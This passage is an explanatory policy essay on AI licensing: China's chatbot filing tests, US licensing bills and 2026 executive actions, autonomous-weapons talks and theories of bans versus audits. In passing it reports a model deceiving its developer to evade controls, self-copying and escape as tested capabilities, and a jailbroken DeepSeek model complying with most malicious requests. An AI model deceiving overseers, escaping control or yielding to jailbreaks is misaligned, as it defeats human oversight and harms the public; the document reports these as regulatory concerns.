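The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company may train a model that breaks every rule in Article 4 and let its own engineers use it.

### The filing

Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing with the regulator. This covers most public chatbots. In practice, the company cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing, so the requirement is more than a duty to notify the government.

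The provider first assesses its own service or hires an outside firm to do so. It then sends the assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the CAC's provincial office. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the service themselves, then pass the application to the national office. An app that merely uses a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter procedure called registration.

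Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services.

### The test

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out what the assessment must cover. It took effect in November 2025 and replaced a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge applications. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine.

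| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
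| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 percent refused |

The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers to nearly all the questions it should answer, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

Article 4 allows no prohibited content, but a model can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. The standard therefore turns an absolute prohibition into a failure rate that a company can measure. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes sets no such rate.

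In this system, the licence enforces the red lines by requiring the provider to show before launch that prohibited answers are rare. Without it, officials would have to look for those answers among millions of private conversations. If a prohibited answer appears after launch, the provider must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the problem.

### How strict is the check?

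The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024 and for more than 600 a year later. Approval is therefore attainable, but it is hard to tell from these numbers how strict the check is, because the regulator lists only successful filings.

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, then passed after months of guesswork and adjustment. The provider writes its own question bank, so the written test may be fairly easy to pass. The officials' tests are probably harder.

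Many products also reach the public without permission or break the rules in other ways. In June 2025 the CAC said the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign's targets included unfiled services and apps that undress people in photographs or clone their voices, but the total doesn't show how many of the products were unfiled.

The check is much less informative about dangerous abilities. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, and it tested downloaded copies without the filters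 DeepSeek runs on its public service. Still, anyone can download those copies, and the Chinese filing covers only the service.

### American licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw licences. He also wanted safety standards with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape, and independent audits to check compliance. A model that failed such a test could not be released, so the proposal would have used licences and audits to enforce a behaviour red line.

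That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They said that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, that misuse is hard to prevent after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, which could include licences to deploy or even develop a model. They also warned that companies might gain too much influence over their regulator.

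Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for AI legislation in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, who would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be for the body to refuse a licence.

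None of this became law. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and the chips and cloud services that developers use. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal, who had earlier proposed licensing models, introduced a bill to make developers above a computing threshold submit their models for testing by the Department of Energy before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The stated purpose of the testing, in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), was to give Congress data on which to base later regulation.

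*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how politics had turned against regulation since OpenAI's early support for licensing. By then, the federal government worried more about slowing AI development and opposed state laws on frontier models.

### A licence without a licensing law

The US government changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to certain models before release. The review could take up to 30 days and would look mainly at cyber capabilities and national security, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

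Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or another model, Fable. The order covered even foreigners on Anthropic's staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Both models became unavailable to the public, presumably because a company can't easily check every user's nationality. By the end of the month the department had allowed their release to specific trusted partners.

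OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners that it had named to officials. The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July, so the delay lasted less than two weeks.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence, although no single one does. The think tank often criticises the administration, but its argument about incentives is sound. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a government request was hard to refuse.

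In August the administration reportedly completed the "voluntary framework" for these reviews but did not publish it, so the American public can't see what the government requires of a frontier model. Chinese companies, by contrast, can read the pass marks for their chatbots. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October the White House had also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

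### Three federal bills

Several plans for a federal law circulated that autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop a release, but would also override state AI laws. By December three other bills had become the main proposals, and none would override stronger state laws.

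Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the act would create a full licensing regime, in which an advanced model needs approval before release. It describes this as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. She wrote the July version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the revised bill.

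Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency powers for "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

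| | China's filing | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs checking | A public service | An advanced model | An advanced model | A frontier model, including one for internal use |
| Who tests it | The provider, then officials | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
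| Does release need approval? | Yes, in practice | Yes | No, but the government can block it | No general approval, but it must meet government standards and can be blocked |
| What is forbidden by name | Listed kinds of content | No specific capability | No specific capability | No specific capability |

If testers disagreed about whether a new model could help a beginner produce a dangerous virus, the MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait until the regulator was satisfied, while the FRONTIER Act would let the developer release the model unless the government decided that the danger justified stopping it.

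The bills also differ in what a developer must show. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed verifier would judge the company's framework, governance and risk monitoring, so a company could pass by having a sound process. The SAFE AI Act would apply the government's standards to the model itself.

In a September letter to senators, a coalition of campaign groups said that the government, "not AI companies", must set mandatory safety standards. The letter, published by ARI (2026), also asked for independent evaluations before companies use models internally or release them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands, although its evaluators would work for the government.

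### Red lines in the bills

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills bans a specific capability for all models. The bills leave the decision to a regulator, which could write such a ban into its standards or judge each model separately.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in this direction. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Officials would set this red line and could move it as the technology changed, without a new law from Congress.

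The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a critical safety incident to include loss of control, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the new regulator receives reports of such incidents, but the definition doesn't bar a model capable of this behaviour from the market.

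Senator Bernie Sanders took the opposite approach in September with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything. A regulator enforcing the ban would need to recognise when a system was approaching that level, because finding out afterwards might be too late. Chinese officials have an easier task because they can read a chatbot's answer and check whether it is on the list.

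### Would a licence protect the largest companies?

Altman's request for licensing in 2023 made many people suspicious. A market leader can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a start-up can, so a licensing requirement may keep out competitors.

The usual reply is that the licence would apply only to the most capable models, which start-ups can't afford to train. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The July FRONTIER Act would require a compliance auditor for every large frontier developer, and a licensed verifier as well for those it classes as "very large". Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this arrangement.

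The leading companies haven't recently behaved as if they expected a licence to protect them. During the GPT-5.6 delay, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Large companies could still gain a less obvious advantage by helping to shape the rules.

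China's hundreds of filed services show that licensing and a crowded market can coexist. But testing a chatbot's answers is much cheaper than testing whether a model could help attack a power grid, so an American licence could be a bigger obstacle.

### Can regulators judge the models?

A licensing authority needs people who understand the technology, and AI companies can usually pay them more. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill relied heavily on a new Under Secretary of Commerce but created the office in one line of its definitions. That official would have had 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and a system for licensing verifiers.

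Supporters reply that private verifiers can supply the expertise. They say verifiers could update their methods faster than Congress could amend a technical standard, and the government would only have to supervise them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, arguing that CAISI can't simply run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet".

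That reply supports research into testing, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a licence soon. If nobody has a good test, a private verifier can't show that a model is safe any better than an official can. Approval might then depend on paperwork or on the verifier's general impression of the company.

The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing another federal framework, warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also suggests that the government could test the models of about five labs faster and more independently than a private testing industry, which would first have to be built. The SAFE AI Act relies on government testing. This avoids the conflict of interest of a company choosing and paying its examiner, but a budget cut could leave the evaluators unable to keep up.

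Companies also object to what examiners would see. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data sharing in an early draft of the FRONTIER Act put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Examiners would need strict confidentiality rules, but limiting their access would make the licence less reliable.

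### Models that anyone can download

A licence for release is most valuable for an open model, because the developer can't recall it once people have downloaded the files. For the same reason, a careful authority might refuse nearly all open releases above some level of capability. Researchers and small companies that adapt such models would lose a cheap alternative to the largest developers' services. An American licence also wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model from a foreign website. Supporters can reply that the most capable models are still American, so the check would at least delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities. How much a delay is worth depends on whether hospitals, power companies and others use the time to improve their defences.

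### Political control over what models say

China's system shows that a government can use a licence to control political speech. The Center for American Progress fears that the US administration could do something similar because its reviews are secret. The administration could demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, or let one party's campaign use a new model before the other's. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, but it points to the administration's legal fight with Anthropic and its order against "woke AI".

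The Center for American Progress wants Congress to authorise temporary government restrictions on releases, with public disclosure, a right to go to court, and perhaps a congressional power to overturn them. A licence with published criteria would be harder to abuse than the current arrangement. Tests for weapons knowledge may need to stay secret, but the government could still publish the reason for a refusal and let a judge see the evidence.

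### Delay, before and after a law

Companies lose sales while they wait for approval, and their competitors may benefit. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and give Chinese developers an advantage. So far the known delays have been much shorter than the usual review of a new drug. But a queue could form if several companies released new models every few weeks and the regulator had only one team to test them.

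A licence required only at release can also come too late, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. That would interrupt research more often, and companies may complain that they can't improve a model without using it.

Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the technology was advancing far faster than people had assumed. Yet most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would gain the emergency power to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law. Until the testing rules took effect, the Secretary would have to rely on evidence from companies, whistleblowers and existing government testers to decide when to use that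 power.

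## Autonomous weapons: prohibit some, regulate the rest

A lethal autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. An example would be a drone that circles a battlefield for hours and strikes any tank its software recognises. One of the Global Call's example red lines would forbid such weapons if they lack meaningful human control. In United Nations talks, many governments favour a "two-tier approach". The *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, submitted on behalf of 42 countries, describes this as prohibiting some types of autonomous weapon and restricting the design and use of others.

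Civilian AI laws mostly do not cover autonomous weapons. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, including those built by private companies. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of each member state and international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. The Act would apply if a police force borrowed an army's targeting software, but none of its prohibitions mentions weapons.

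### The two tiers

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They began in 2014 (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a draft covering lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

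The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft, prohibits any autonomous weapon that can't be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. This includes weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon when its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Under the draft, countries should not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't comply, although they may keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

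For all other autonomous weapons, the draft asks governments to:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself
- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing what the law requires
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning
- make sure that someone can switch it off in time, or that it disables itself
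- test it in realistic conditions and train the people who operate it
- review its legality before use and again after any significant modification

The draft uses "prohibited" for the bans but mostly "should" for these measures. Each government would review its own weapons, and the draft encourages but does not require governments to share their review practices. This oversight is even weaker than the EU's rules for most high-risk systems, which let providers check their own systems but allow an authority to inspect the results later.

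### Where the border runs

Whether a weapon is prohibited or regulated depends on its design and on how and where a military uses it. A weapon that attacks large warships might be lawful in a marked area of open sea, where its operators can predict what it will hit. The same weapon could be illegal near a busy port if it sometimes mistakes ferries for warships.

Critics can fairly object that the bans add little, because armies are already barred from using weapons that break humanitarian law. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, accepted the draft of July 2026 as a good enough basis for negotiations but asked for two more rules.

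One of the bans proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that such a weapon could be used in realistic combat without a significant risk of illegal killings, since it would have to recognise civilians as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

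The other would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a legitimate target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to carrying commuters by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status. The December draft restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the July draft dropped the restriction.

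These examples apply the July draft and the ICRC's additions:

| Weapon | July 2026 draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| One whose operators can't predict what it will hit in a crowded city | Prohibited there | Prohibited there |
| One that attacks warships in a marked area of open sea | Allowed, with restrictions | Allowed, with restrictions |
| One that attacks buses when they appear to carry troops | Allowed if it can comply with humanitarian law | Not allowed |
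| One that attacks anyone who appears to carry a rifle | Allowed if it can comply with humanitarian law | Prohibited |

The ICRC's proposed ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so a drone that recognises and destroys tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crews. The proposed wording would prohibit an automatic gun that guards a military base in an empty desert, where it is unlikely to meet a civilian, and an army could argue that this goes too far. But an inspector could apply such a simple rule by checking what the weapon is built to recognise, without estimating how often it makes mistakes.

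### Which weapons count as autonomous

Governments also disagreed about which weapons the rules should cover. The group rejected proposals to define autonomous weapons by their purpose or primary function. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in the session on 4 September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. An air defence system with an automatic mode would therefore probably count, even if its crew normally approves every shot.

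He also explained an exception for specific groups of targets that people have chosen. A weapon may fall outside the definition if officers identify a particular column of tanks and send the weapon to destroy it, but falls within it if they tell the weapon to attack any tank in a valley, because the software then decides which tanks to hit.

At the same session, Turkey put on record its understanding that references to human control don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a human authorised earlier. Turkey also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

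### What the United States and Russia removed

The group adopted its final report by consensus that night, so all 128 countries had to accept it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post, describes how American and Russian diplomats spent almost 15 hours revising the document on the last day. They removed:

- a requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably
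- a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack
- a provision on ethical considerations

According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also omits earlier references to the design and development of these weapons, and to making their decisions explainable and traceable. It still requires human control and judgement.

Losing the predictability requirement weakens the prohibitions as well as the restrictions. The draft bans using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, and an army can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. The ICRC had called the requirements on predictability and reliability essential because, together with the ban, they put the law against indiscriminate attacks into practice. If the draft omits them, a government could more easily claim that its weapon is legal without producing test results.

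In den Bosch called the agreed text "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting a week later. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty. Both statements are in the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, despite its omissions.

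### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol, and a clear majority backed a 2028 deadline. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

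The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. At the September meeting it had also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war, and that each country should decide how to keep humans in control. More accurate weapons could spare some civilians, but the two-tier approach would leave them legal, so the argument about reducing harm works better against a complete ban than against the proposal in Geneva.

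Since the CCW decides by consensus, any country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the final night. Under the text at about 2 a.m., governments would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, the two tiers, was gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome.

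The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

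Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so the treaty wouldn't bind two of the leading developers of these weapons. It could still bind dozens of other armies and make it harder for manufacturers to sell to them. Waiting is also risky, because activists report that armed drones have already chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale.

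### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic, a supplier to the US Defense Department, briefly set limits on military AI that no treaty or statute contained. Its terms ruled out using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The following month he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept similar terms, but the company refused to drop the two restrictions.

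Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without a human, but accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential for national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with this.

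The Pentagon replied that it didn't intend to do either, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces lawfully use a product. Commanders need to know that a system will work in an emergency, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label designed to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It accepted lawful use as the general standard but said its contract and technical safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

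Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply chain designation while it reviewed the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies but remained shut out of defence contracts. These interim rulings concerned the government's powers and did not settle whether a supplier or the government should set limits on military AI.

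The Pentagon has the better argument about democratic control, but "lawful use" is a weak limit when the government can change the relevant rules by itself. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive from 2023, which requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September. If the new version requires less human judgement, a contract that allows any lawful use will allow more without anyone renegotiating it. Congress could prevent this by writing the requirement into law.

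A supplier's limit binds only that company's customers, and the government can go to a competitor, as it did within hours. The limit can also be narrow. IANS cites an earlier Washington Post report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help pick out almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. This need not break a rule against fully autonomous weapons if humans approve the strikes, but one team checking 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have less than a minute and a half for each. The provision on human review that the United States and Russia removed in September dealt with this kind of use.

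### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump said only that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

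The agreement is a modest step, since the two countries had previously agreed on human control only for nuclear weapons. But its scope is unclear. Bessent's version covers all military decisions made with AI, whereas *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as covering major ones and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The leaders also did not say what counts as involvement. An officer who approves each strike is involved, but one who switches on a weapon and lets it choose targets for a week arguably is too.

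## Proposed rules for choosing between a ban, a licence, an audit and a risk tier

At the autonomous weapons talks, many governments wanted to ban some weapons and regulate the rest. Most general theories of AI regulation start with the same division but disagree about what to ban and what to regulate. Some writers would decide by the severity of the harm, and others by what each party can prove. Another group would ban very little and rely mainly on existing law.

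### Ban the most severe risks

People often picture the EU AI Act as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top and unregulated systems at the bottom. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) relates the Act to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle of safety engineering. Under ALARP, engineers rule out intolerable risks and accept negligible ones. They accept a risk between these extremes only after reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In Teichmann's account, the Act's bans cover intolerable risks and its high-risk tier covers those in between.

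The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann concludes that a provider should not release a system if the best available safeguards can't achieve this. On this reading, the high-risk tier contains its own ban, so lawmakers don't need to list every intolerable system in advance. But the provider usually judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical limit on bias or intrusion.

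A lawmaker deciding whether to ban a use of AI needs to know how severe the harm could be, how far safeguards can reduce it, and what people would lose under a ban. Severity alone doesn't explain where the EU drew its lines. The EU allows tumour-detection software with safeguards, even though a missed tumour can cost a patient's life. Careful design makes this software safer, and patients gain a great deal from it. The EU bans software that infers anger from a call-centre worker's voice, although it doesn't threaten anyone's life. Legislators doubted that emotion recognition worked.

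### Let red lines state the result and other instruments prove it

In a World Economic Forum piece, Stuart Russell and colleagues treat a red line as a result that developers must guarantee, for example that a system will never copy itself. Auditors can check a system against this requirement, and a licensing authority can use it as a test before release. After release, automated tools monitor the system, and a shutdown mechanism stops it if it starts to cross the line.

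Russell and colleagues want a red line to cover behaviour that is clear enough to measure and obviously unacceptable, and to apply in the same way across contexts, countries and times. They admit that some of their own examples fall short. For instance, they would forbid AI systems to discriminate, but countries protect different groups. They would also forbid advice on weapons of mass destruction, but whether a piece of advice is useful depends on what the user already knows.

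The requirement to apply across contexts would exclude much of the EU's list, including the ban on emotion recognition, which applies only at work and in education. The three properties suit a worldwide rule about machine behaviour better than a ban limited to particular settings.

Some bans also do not depend on anything the other instruments could establish. An employer that reads its employees' emotions breaks the EU's ban however well the software works, so a safety case would be pointless. The ban needs someone to look for breaches, but many existing prohibitions do not assign anyone to do this.

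### Treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its provider justifies it

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale propose reversing the burden of proof. High-risk AI would be illegal until its provider has shown a public authority that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They called this "unlawfulness by default" in an earlier working paper, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022).

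One argument for checking products before release is that penalties often come too late. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, after many people had grown attached to it, and some users became distressed when they lost it. The authority had to choose between tolerating a product it considered illegal and hurting the people it was protecting. A check before release would have avoided this choice.

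Malgieri and Pasquale also point out that a licence can separate good and bad uses of the same technique. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have distinctive tremors in their mouse movements. A hospital could get a licence to use this finding for early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not. A complete ban would also prevent the diagnosis.

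The scheme would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and might at first cover systems that affect more than a million people. Fees could help pay for the authority. A company might abandon its promises once it had a licence, so the authority could require regular audits and renewals. American companies might object that licensing AI restricts free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare the scheme to a parade permit, which balances the marchers' rights against the need for safe streets.

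The hardest of the five tests is whether a system is appropriate. The tremor software might be equally accurate for the hospital and for the company that discriminates, so testing for accuracy wouldn't separate the two uses. Someone has to decide that diagnosis is a legitimate purpose and discrimination is not. If the legislature hasn't done so, the licensing authority will make value judgments that elected politicians should make.

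An authority would also struggle to license every system in the high-risk tier, which includes ordinary hiring and credit programs. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing could impede useful safety research by placing a disproportionate burden on organisations with few resources. A licence therefore seems better suited to a small number of powerful systems than to the whole tier.

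### Don't rely on procedure alone

Woodrow Hartzog, who with Evan Selinger opposes any regulated use of facial recognition, told a US Senate subcommittee that audits, certification and transparency rules for AI are "half measures" (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, 2023). He said they are necessary, but by themselves create only "a veneer of accountability". Companies can turn them into a box-checking exercise and keep the business model that caused the harm.

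Hartzog also thinks that lawmakers who go straight to safeguards never ask whether a system should exist. Removing bias can make a system more dangerous, because powerful organisations will find it more useful. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues likewise argue that unbiased systems still threaten vulnerable people.

Hartzog would keep the audits and add duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people an AI system affects. He would ban practices including emotion recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, and fully automated hiring and firing. He also supports licensing to make companies justify themselves before they enter the market.

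New York City's audit law partly supports him because it sets no minimum impact ratio, although published ratios can help rejected applicants in court. Bans can also become a formality. If lawmakers banned fully automated hiring, an employer could pay a manager to approve every rejection without reading the application. The law would then have to define a genuine review and add another procedure for checking that reviews took place.

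### Ban little and rely on existing law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that existing law makes no exception for AI. State attorneys general can already use laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection. The institute highlights a recommendation that Congress consider strengthening enforcement against AI impersonation scams before drafting new laws. In a separate article, it argues that general laws adapt better to new technology.

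In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts rules on uses such as hiring and policing but doubts that governments can control the development of more capable models. From outside, training a dangerous model looks much like running a weather forecast, whereas companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin also expects doctors, farmers and others who benefit from AI to oppose lasting limits on its development. He would settle for some transparency and accountability from the leading developers.

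Koonin probably overstates how hard it is to find those developers. He says a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, proposes regulating these companies themselves, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. A regulator could then supervise a company even as its models changed. The proposal doesn't cover narrow systems such as hiring programs.

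Relying on existing law usually means acting after the harm, which works badly when victims don't sue or companies can't pay. In Shavell's model, regulation alone also works badly, because a regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company's activity is, so a uniform standard is too strict for some and too lenient for others. If lawmakers combine regulation with liability, the regulator can set a minimum and the threat of damages can push the more dangerous companies to do more.

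Insurance could make liability more effective, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to care how safe its customers are. But this applies only to harms the customers are liable for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, therefore treats the scope of liability as the limit on what insurers can do.

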